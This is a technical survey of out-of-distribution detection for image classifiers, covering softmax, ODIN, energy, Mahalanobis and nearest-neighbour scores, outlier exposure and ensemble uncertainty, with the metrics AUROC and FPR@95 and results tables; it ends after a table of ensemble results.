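# Combining out-of-distribution detectors with uncertainty estimation, and testing the combination fairly

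## What the two kinds of method do, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that lie outside the range of data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign every picture to one class from a fixed list. If the only classes are cat and dog, the classifier must label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace this confidence to training. The network learned whatever visual features distinguish cats from dogs, and an aeroplane can have some of those features while looking like neither animal.

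The arithmetic of the last step makes an answer unavoidable. The network's layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the *features* (the activations of the layer just before the class scores). A final layer turns the features into *logits*, one raw score per class. The *softmax* function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. With a logit a for cat and b for dog,

p(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

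The two probabilities add up to one for any picture, so no probability is left for "neither". A picture of an aeroplane with logits of 4 and 0 is classified as a cat with probability 98%. Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of −6 and −10 also give 98%, even though both are very low. The probability rises quickly with the gap, from 73% at a gap of 1 to 88% at a gap of 2.

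### Semantic and covariate shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of a common benchmark suite, defines this more precisely. A new distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region of images and labels contains more than that share of the new distribution and practically none of the training distribution. For example, photographs of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of labelled animals.

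Data can drift away from the training set in two ways. *Semantic shift* brings in new classes, as the aeroplane does. *Covariate shift* changes how the images look but leaves the classes alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define covariate shift as a change in only P(X), the distribution of images, and semantic shift as a change in both P(X) and P(Y), the distribution of labels. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead define semantic shift with P(X) held fixed, which taken literally would mean that new objects appear without any change in the images. They make the sounder practical point that when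 a classifier trained on ImageNet (a photo collection with 1,000 classes) is given scene photographs from the Places dataset, both shifts happen together, so a good detection result does not show which of them the detector picked up.

Most work on detection aims to detect semantic shift rather than changes such as blur, because users generally want a classifier to label a blurred dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious system should reject any input that departs from its training data.

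Benchmarks also grade OOD images by how close they are to the training data. For a classifier of apes and bears, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give a meerkat as an example of *near-OOD* and a house number as an example of *far-OOD*. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark suite (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ visibly in style. This distinction works for CIFAR-10, a small-image dataset with ten everyday classes, where digits or textures are clearly far, but ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how hard existing detectors found them, and papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keep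 that sorting. As a result, near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the sets were sorted, and only on CIFAR is their greater difficulty an empirical finding.

### The softmax baseline

The standard baseline keeps the softmax output and puts it to a second use. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2017, took the largest class probability,

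MSP(x) = max over classes k of p(k | x),

and treated a low value as a warning. This maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no retraining and no extra computation. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2017 paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" itself, and with the habit of reusing ordinary datasets as OOD test sets.

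MSP is misleading as a probability but much more useful for ranking inputs. A handwritten-digit classifier given random Gaussian noise assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also fed scene photographs from the SUN database to a CIFAR-10 network. Its average confidence on them was high, at 72%, but a CIFAR-10 test image still scored higher than a scene in 95% of random pairs. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the test image scored higher in 91% of pairs with scenes and 88% of pairs with noise. When Jaeger and colleagues later compared confidence scores from several research fields over a wide range of shifts, a plain softmax score performed best overall.

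### Being sure of the class and belonging to the data

MSP indicates which class a network predicts and how confident it is, but OOD detection has to determine whether the input resembles the training data at all. Uncertainty methods refine the confidence estimate, for instance by comparing several networks trained from different random starts (a deep ensemble) or repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (MC dropout). Dedicated detectors use scores designed to identify inputs unlike the training data, such as energy, which is computed from the logits, or Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

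The two questions can have different answers for the same input. A photograph of a cat and a dog belongs to the training distribution, but the right class is unclear. The aeroplane does not belong, but the network may be sure it is a cat. Li and colleagues measured both cases on ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers were unusually uncertain about ImageNet images that show objects from several classes. When these images were paired at random with images of unknown classes, the classifiers were more confident about the ImageNet image in only about 60% of pairs. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced the same uncertainties as ordinary ID images, so uncertainty detected them no better than chance.

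Designing a score for OOD detection does not remove the difficulty, because the features still come from a classifier. In the same paper, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats' features, and Mahalanobis distance ranked the pairs correctly only 54% of the time. The paper concludes that classifiers trained on ID data alone are the wrong tool for OOD detection. Its experiments support a narrower claim, that these scores fail on identifiable kinds of input. On the SUN scenes, high confidence and ID membership nearly always went together. How often they do depends on the test images, which is why the choice of test set matters so much.

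Dividing uncertainty by source can bring it closer to the question of whether an input belongs. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle what the word means. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a silhouette too blurred for anyone to identify causes aleatoric uncertainty, and a breed missing from the training photographs causes epistemic uncertainty.

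*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that an aeroplane need not produce high epistemic uncertainty, even if it is far from all the training data. The paper lists the expectation that it will among the misleading implications of the usual account. It also finds that researchers use "epistemic" for density-based, information-based and variance-based formulas, which measure different things. Readers can therefore check a claim that epistemic uncertainty detects OOD inputs only if they know which formula was used.

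### Threshold, AUROC and FPR@95

Each of these methods produces a confidence score s(x), which is higher when the input looks more in-distribution. Uncertainty estimates are negated so that they follow the same convention. The user picks a threshold, and the system accepts inputs that score at or above it and rejects the rest. A higher threshold rejects more out-of-distribution inputs, but also more in-distribution ones.

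*AUROC* summarises all thresholds at once. As the threshold moves, one can plot the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted. This is the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The area has a convenient meaning: it equals the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input, with half credit for ties,

AUROC = P(s(ID) > s(OOD)) + ½ P(s(ID) = s(OOD)).

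Chance gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The percentages of "random pairs" above are AUROC values.

*FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that pass a single threshold, set at the 5th percentile of the ID scores so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better.

A detector can do well on AUROC and as badly as possible on FPR@95. Suppose every OOD input gets the same score, at the 11th percentile of the ID scores. A random ID input then scores higher than a random OOD input 89% of the time, so AUROC is 89%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel rate as "good" on a scale they call debatable. But the threshold for FPR@95 is at the 5th percentile of the ID scores, so the detector accepts every OOD input and FPR@95 is 100%.

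Both numbers are correct. A user who can accept rejecting slightly more than 11% of good inputs can raise the threshold past the cluster and catch every OOD input, which AUROC reflects but FPR@95 does not. For a user who can reject only 5%, the detector is useless, and AUROC does not show this. Suppose another detector scores half the OOD inputs below every ID input and the other half at the ID median. Its AUROC is 75% and its FPR@95 is 50%, so it ranks below the detector with the 11th-percentile cluster on AUROC but above it on FPR@95.

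Real results show the same reversal. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports results for MSP on a CIFAR-100 network. Measured by AUROC, MSP detected Gaussian noise better than small crops from the scene dataset LSUN (84.3% against 80.3%). Measured by FPR@95, it did worse on noise and almost completely failed (99.2% against 74.0%). In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts step by step, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes detectors that separate clean from anomalous moments well but have trouble crossing their calibrated alarm threshold in time.

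Papers differ on which inputs they treat as positive when computing FPR@95, so readers need to check the convention before comparing results. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as do Liang and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Other work sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected; *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes its FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD. In the worked example, FPR@95 is 100% with ID as positive and 11% with OOD as positive. OpenOOD treated ID as positive in its first version and OOD as positive in v1.5. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, which stays the same when both the labels and the sign of the score are swapped.

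Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They also noted that a threshold that depends on the OOD set changes from one test set to the next, whereas a deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs. They instead used ID data to set the threshold for ODIN, Liang and colleagues' refinement of MSP. With 5% of CIFAR-10 images rejected, the detector missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet images and 51% of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, almost the same as in the worked example.

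Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If 1% of inputs are OOD and FPR@95 is 50%, then out of 10,000 inputs the detector rejects 50 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution ones, so about nine in ten rejections are wrong.

### What a combination has to gain

Two scores are easy to combine, even though they are usually on different scales. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) expresses each score in units of its standard deviation on ID validation images, then adds the second at half weight. The combination is worthwhile only if it outperforms the better of the two scores on the same classifier and test inputs. Outperforming the weaker score or the average performance of the two proves little.

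For that to happen, the parts must fail on different inputs. According to *CORE* (2026), scores computed from the same features tend to degrade together when those features are poor. But failing on different inputs is not enough. When *TriScore* (2026) tested three scores on adversarially altered images, each score caught 2–9% of the images that the other two missed. Yet with total false alarms on ID data limited to 5%, the combination caught about as many images as the best single score. This can happen because three detectors that each reject 5% of ID inputs may together reject up to 15%, so each must reject fewer to keep the total at 5%.

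Adding a worthless second score as a control helps to show where a gain comes from. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) started from a Mahalanobis-type detector and added other scores by a fixed rule, across 24 pairings of network and benchmark. One added score, which measures how unusual an image's path is through the network's layers, lowered FPR@95 by 3.4 points on average and helped in 22 pairings. Adding random noise instead raised FPR@95 by 0.8 points and helped in none, so the combination rule was not producing the gain. But adding relative Mahalanobis distance, a close variant of the starting score, lowered FPR@95 by 3.1 points and also helped in 22. So an improvement by itself is weak evidence that the second score adds a different kind of information.

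A combination can also help catch a classifier's wrong answers, which AUROC and FPR@95 don't measure. A detector scores better on both measures for accepting an in-distribution image of a cat, even if the classifier then calls it a dog. Jaeger and colleagues object to this because most users want to catch wrong answers, whatever their source. For classifiers of EEG brain recordings, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that rejecting inputs with low MSP raised accuracy on ID data, that only a dedicated detector protected effectively against OOD data, and that using both gave the highest accuracy in both conditions.

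## How dedicated detectors score an input

MSP does not show whether the logits were high or low overall. Dedicated detectors compute their scores from values earlier in the computation. ODIN and the energy score use the logits, while Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance use the features. All four work with any trained classifier. Outlier exposure instead changes how the classifier is trained.

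### ODIN

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a number T, the *temperature*, before applying the softmax, and it alters the image slightly before scoring it. With z_k for the logit of class k, the score is

S(x; T) = max over classes k of exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1 this is MSP. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000, at which a ten-class network gives every class a probability close to 10%. The tiny differences that remain still rank the images, and the ranking differs from MSP's. When T is much larger than the differences between logits,

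S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + G / T),

where K is the number of classes and G is the average gap between the top logit and all K logits. At T = 1, a class far behind the leader hardly affects the score, however far behind it is. At high T, every gap counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats, dogs and trucks. A photograph of a cat beside a dog produces logits of 6, 5 and 0, and an unfamiliar object produces 5, 3 and 3. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 73% for the photograph and 79% for the unfamiliar object, so the unfamiliar object wrongly gets the higher score. The top logit exceeds the average logit by 2.3 for the photograph and 1.3 for the unfamiliar object. At a high temperature, MSP depends mainly on this gap, so the photograph scores higher.

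*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to temperature moving the softmax score back towards the logits. It restores the gaps between logits but not their overall level, so logits of 4 and 0 still get the same score as −6 and −10. With only two classes, temperature cannot change the ranking of inputs. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the average gap as a score, LogitGap, and leave out the lowest logits because these mostly add noise. They argue that LogitGap's advantage over a softmax score grows with temperature. But by the approximation above, the two rankings converge as T rises, so LogitGap improves on a high-temperature softmax mainly by leaving out the low logits.

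ODIN's other change is to the image:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).

The gradient ∇ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the score. ODIN moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, then scores the altered image. Adversarial attacks use the same calculation to make a classifier fail. ODIN's change raises the score for both ID and OOD images, but usually more for ID images, which makes the two groups easier to separate. This requires a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network.

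In Liang and colleagues' original tests, ODIN accepted only 1.0% of Gaussian noise images on the CIFAR-100 network where MSP had almost completely failed to detect them. For small crops of LSUN scenes, it nearly halved FPR@95, to 39.6%. However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 images from that set. They report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate OOD classes, and ODIN then did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 82.9% on near-OOD images, against 88.0% for MSP, and 88.0% on far-OOD images, against 90.7% for MSP. Tuning may not explain the whole reversal, because Zhang and colleagues also used a different network and different test sets.

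### The energy score

Unlike ODIN, the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level of the logits. Energy is lower for familiar inputs, so the confidence score is its negative:

−E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k).

This *log-sum-exp* is a smooth version of the maximum. It is never below the highest logit and exceeds it by at most log K. For logits of 4 and 0 it is 4.02, and for −6 and −10, which MSP scores the same, it is −5.98. The two scores are related exactly by

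log MSP(x) = z_max − (−E(x)).

Familiar images tend to have both a high top logit and a high −E, so the subtraction in MSP cancels much of the useful difference. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image with softmax confidences of 100% and 99%, but −E values of 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score discards most of the information about how the classes compare. Logits of 4 and 4 score 4.69, higher than logits of 4 and 0, so an image isn't penalized when two classes have equally high logits. On a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD sets, energy lowered average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised average AUROC by only one point, to 91.9%. AUROC fell on two of the sets, house numbers and textures.

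Liu and colleagues argue that energy is also better founded than softmax confidence because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Standard training does not guarantee this alignment. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image shifts its energy by that amount but leaves its softmax probabilities, and so the training loss, unchanged. The paper's gradient formula also shows this, since each training step lowers the energy of the correct class and raises the energies of the others, and these changes cancel exactly. If familiar images still get higher logits, that is an observed tendency of trained networks, which a different network might not share.

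*TriScore* identifies another weakness, that some classes get larger logits on ID data even when the evidence for them is no stronger. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit on ID images before computing energy.

### Mahalanobis distance

Logits are weighted sums of the features, and the weights serve only to tell the training classes apart. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, work with the features themselves. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each training class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how features spread around their class averages. The score of an image with features f(x) is

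M(x) = − min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the features have variance 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of two units adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second. The score uses the features and the training labels, but not the logits or the weights that produce them.

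The formula assumes that every class follows a Gaussian distribution of the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that such distributions would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, and suggest that a softmax classifier's features might therefore be Gaussian. This is weak support, since many other distributions give the same form. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption.

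In the 2018 experiments, much of the success came from two additions. The first alters the image as ODIN does, but to raise M(x). The second computes M(x) at several layers of the network and adds the results, using weights fitted on validation images. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, the plain score had an FPR@95 of 45%, compared with 68% for MSP and 13% for ODIN. Altering the image lowered it to 8%, and using both additions lowered it to 4%. The layer ensemble performed poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 60.4% for near-OOD images, compared with 84.2% for the last layer alone, and on ImageNet it was 49.7%, no better than chance.

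Even the plain score works much better on some networks than on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of images that people checked by hand to exclude ImageNet objects. FPR@95 was 31.3% for a vision transformer with 84.5% classification accuracy, but 58.2% for SwinV2-B, which had 87.1% accuracy. They attribute the difference to how much the length of the feature vectors varies. Under the Gaussian assumption, length should vary little within a class, as it did for the vision transformer, but in SwinV2-B it varied widely. Images with long feature vectors were therefore far from every class average and scored as OOD, while images with short ones scored as ID, regardless of which they were.

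The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance. This lowered FPR@95 for SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved. Two of those three belong to a family of vision transformers whose feature lengths were not a problem to begin with, which supports the diagnosis.

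### Nearest-neighbour distance

Sun and colleagues avoid assuming any shape for the classes. They also divide each feature vector by its length, giving z(x), and store the resulting vectors for all training images. The score is

−r_k(x) = −‖z(x) − z_(k)‖,

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Using a neighbour further down the list makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The method discards the logits, the class labels and the length of the feature vector, and its memory cost grows with the training set.

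On a CIFAR-10 network, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR@95 of 29.2% over five OOD sets, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for energy. Mahalanobis distance did much better than nearest-neighbour distance on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on the Places scene photographs (83.5% against 47.8%). Training the network with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together in feature space, lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11.1%. On Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models, however, nearest-neighbour distance averaged 48.9%, worse than even the plain Mahalanobis score.

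Zhang and colleagues ran these scores on common networks and test sets. The table lists each score's AUROC percentages and what it uses and discards. *Relative* Mahalanobis distance is the class distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, which reduces the weight of variation unrelated to class.

| Score | Uses | Discards | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
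|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Gaps between logits | Overall logit level | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | Gaps between logits, image gradient | Overall logit level | 82.9 / 88.0 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | Level of the highest logits | Most of how the classes compare | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | Features, class averages, covariance | Logits | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one overall Gaussian | Logits | 89.8 / 92.2 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
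| Nearest neighbour | Direction of the features | Feature length, labels, logits | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

No score is best in every case, and on near-OOD ImageNet images none beats MSP by more than about a point. The ranking also depends on how the network was trained. Mahalanobis distance came last on ImageNet in this comparison, which used a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 with a different training recipe and 81% accuracy on the same five OOD sets. In their test, Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR@95 of all the methods, 49.5% against 72.0% for MSP.

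### Outlier exposure

All the scores so far leave the network as it is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead train the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of images from outside its classes. The loss has two terms:

L = mean over ID images of [−log p(y | x)] + λ × mean over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′)].

The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class y rises. The second is smallest when the network gives an outlier x′ probability 1/K for every class. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and fine-tuned already trained networks for ten passes through the data. For CIFAR, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, after removing the CIFAR images from it. They then used MSP as the score, as before.

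AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Some of the benefit extended to images quite different from the outliers used in training. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. But the outliers had to be varied, because when they were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD images no better than before.

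Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. Their loss penalises ID images whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another. On CIFAR-10, this brought average FPR@95 to 3.3%, against 8.5% for the original form of outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that under the ideal solution to this loss, the energy score ranks images exactly as a binary classifier between the ID data and the training outliers would. The network thus learns which of two known collections an image resembles, and its ranking of images unlike either depends on how it generalises.

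This makes overlap between the outliers and the test images a serious problem. Zhang and colleagues found and removed such an overlap in the first version of OpenOOD. When the outliers and test images shared no classes, outlier exposure still raised AUROC on near-OOD images from 88.0% to 94.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 88.3% for CIFAR-100. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the gain was only 1.5 points, and AUROC on far-OOD images fell by about a point.

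Li and colleagues found a different drawback of outlier exposure. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it and tested them on covariate shifts, which were new images of the same ten classes, including corrupted images and images from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues, using the same architecture and outliers, found a loss of only 0.4 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so a standard accuracy check could easily miss the larger loss. Li and colleagues tested only one architecture and one outlier collection, and the size of the loss may differ with others.

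A detector with an explicit "none of these" class still depends on the outliers chosen to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### What the features can reveal

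Li and colleagues' larger argument is that a network trained without outliers may never learn the features that would separate a new class from a known one, as the dogs mistaken for cats showed. To estimate how often this happens, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID images and images from the same OOD set it will be tested on. They tested it on held-out images, using four ImageNet networks and three OOD sets: textures, iNaturalist nature photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that are outside the usual thousand.

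On the difficult sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 100% irreducible, because no score can recover a distinction that the features lack. This is a convincing estimate but not a strict bound. The oracle's boundary in feature space is flat, while those of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are curved and could in principle separate some images that the oracle cannot.

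Ordinary detectors fall well short of the oracle for a different reason. The features contain useful information, but the detector cannot identify which directions matter. Li and colleagues pooled the ID and OOD features, found the directions of greatest variation, and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. AUROC rose by over 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the right directions depend on the OOD set, so a user who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect cannot choose them in advance. On one vision transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist.

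Describing the ID data more accurately does not necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the Gaussian model fitted the ImageNet features less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for another kind of detector, which measures how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. In 19 settings covering images, text and scanned documents, a classifier trained with OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 87–100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. The gap was large for one held-out newsgroup, where the classifier reached 88% and the detectors only 51–60%, and smaller for office memos, where the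 classifier reached 98.5% and the best detector 93.7%.

The same paper shows that a faulty benchmark can produce a similar gap. In an earlier test on memos, the labelled classifier scored 100% and the main detector 32.6%, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data also included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector scored 91.1%. Researchers need to check that the OOD class was absent from training before attributing a large gap to the detector.

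Logit scores are computed from the features, so they lack any information the features leave out. They also do not reliably distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. These errors are common. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 of 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for maximum logit, entropy and energy. They extend their criticism to scores that combine features with logits, and to epistemic uncertainty.

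### Pretraining, larger models and newer scores

Li and colleagues agree that it helps to train a network on more varied images so that it learns more of the missing features. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR@95 for MSP was 77% with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. But the oracle's shortfall remained above 5% even for this model, and it shrank slowly as models grew. The best of six standard scores also stayed below the oracle at every model size, and irrelevant directions again accounted for much of the difference.

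Müller and Hein's results allow a rough comparison between the effects of model size and pretraining data. The ConvNeXt V2 family of convolutional networks comes in several sizes, with or without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With normalised Mahalanobis distance as the score, FPR@95 fell from 44.4% for the smallest version to 36.2% for the largest without this pretraining, and from 28.6% to 18.8% with it. So the smallest network with this pretraining did better than the largest without it.

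Part of this gain may arise because pretraining included the test classes. SSB-hard, one of Müller and Hein's five test sets, consists of ImageNet-21K classes, as does ImageNet-OOD. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found a sudden rise in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no change in classification accuracy. Such pretraining is useful if the same classes appear in practice, but the result is too favourable as a measure of how well a detector handles new classes.

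The newer scores address a different part of the criticism, because they correct some of the faults in the distance using ID data alone. Dividing features by their length is one such correction. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) goes further and adjusts how much of the length to keep, using a rule based only on the geometry of the ID features. In most of its settings, this rule did better than a fixed normalisation, and it could come close to tuning with the OOD images themselves. Knowing the OOD set therefore helps less when choosing a normalisation, but rescaling feature lengths cannot add a distinction that the network never learned.

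## Detecting unfamiliar inputs through model uncertainty

The detectors above examine a single trained network. Uncertainty methods instead compare several predictions for the same image. Different versions of a classifier should give similar predictions for images like those they were trained on. If they were trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, their predictions for an aeroplane may differ, because the training data doesn't determine how to label it.

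### MC dropout and deep ensembles

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. It normally stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues it at test time. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ran each image through a classifier 30 times, switching off a new random selection of units each time. They averaged the 30 softmax outputs and measured how evenly the average spread its probability over the classes. A more even spread means more uncertainty.

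A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, gets its variety from training. Several networks with the same architecture learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. At test time every network classifies the image, and the ensemble averages the softmax outputs of its M members:

p̄(k | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k | x).

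Xia and Bouganis (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the members of a deep ensemble reach quite different solutions to the same training problem. Their predictions therefore vary more than those of methods that make small changes around one solution.

### Splitting total uncertainty in two

The usual measure of spread is *entropy*,

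H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and log K when K classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The entropy of the averaged prediction, or total entropy, splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + MI.

The first part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information (MI), which they usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty. MI is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's, so it measures how far the members' predictions are from the ensemble's on average. It is zero only when all members predict the same probabilities.

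Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies images as cats or dogs. For one image, the networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so total entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Mutual information (MI) is total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which here is 0.368 nats. For another image, both networks predict (0.5, 0.5). Total and average entropy are both 0.693 nats, so MI is zero.

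MI distinguishes these two images, but total entropy and the MSP of the averaged prediction do not. The first image seems to reveal a gap in what the networks learned, because each network makes a fairly confident prediction and the predictions conflict. The second could be the blurred silhouette that nobody can identify. MI therefore seems to address the complaint that uncertainty scores fail to separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. If it worked as intended, it would accept the silhouette and reject the aeroplane.

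### A test on ImageNet photographs

Xia and Bouganis tested this expectation. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and evaluated them on nine OOD sets. These included nature photographs, textures, medical images, generated noise and other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200. The table gives FPR@95 and AUROC as percentages, and single-network figures are averages over the five networks.

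| Score | Networks run | Mean FPR@95 | Mean AUROC | FPR@95, similar ImageNet classes | FPR@95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 62.1 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Energy | 1 | 47.7 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Total entropy | 5 | 58.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| Average entropy | 5 | 57.5 | 88.1 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
| MI | 5 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 90.1 |
| Average energy | 5 | 43.4 | 90.2 | 80.5 | 40.1 |

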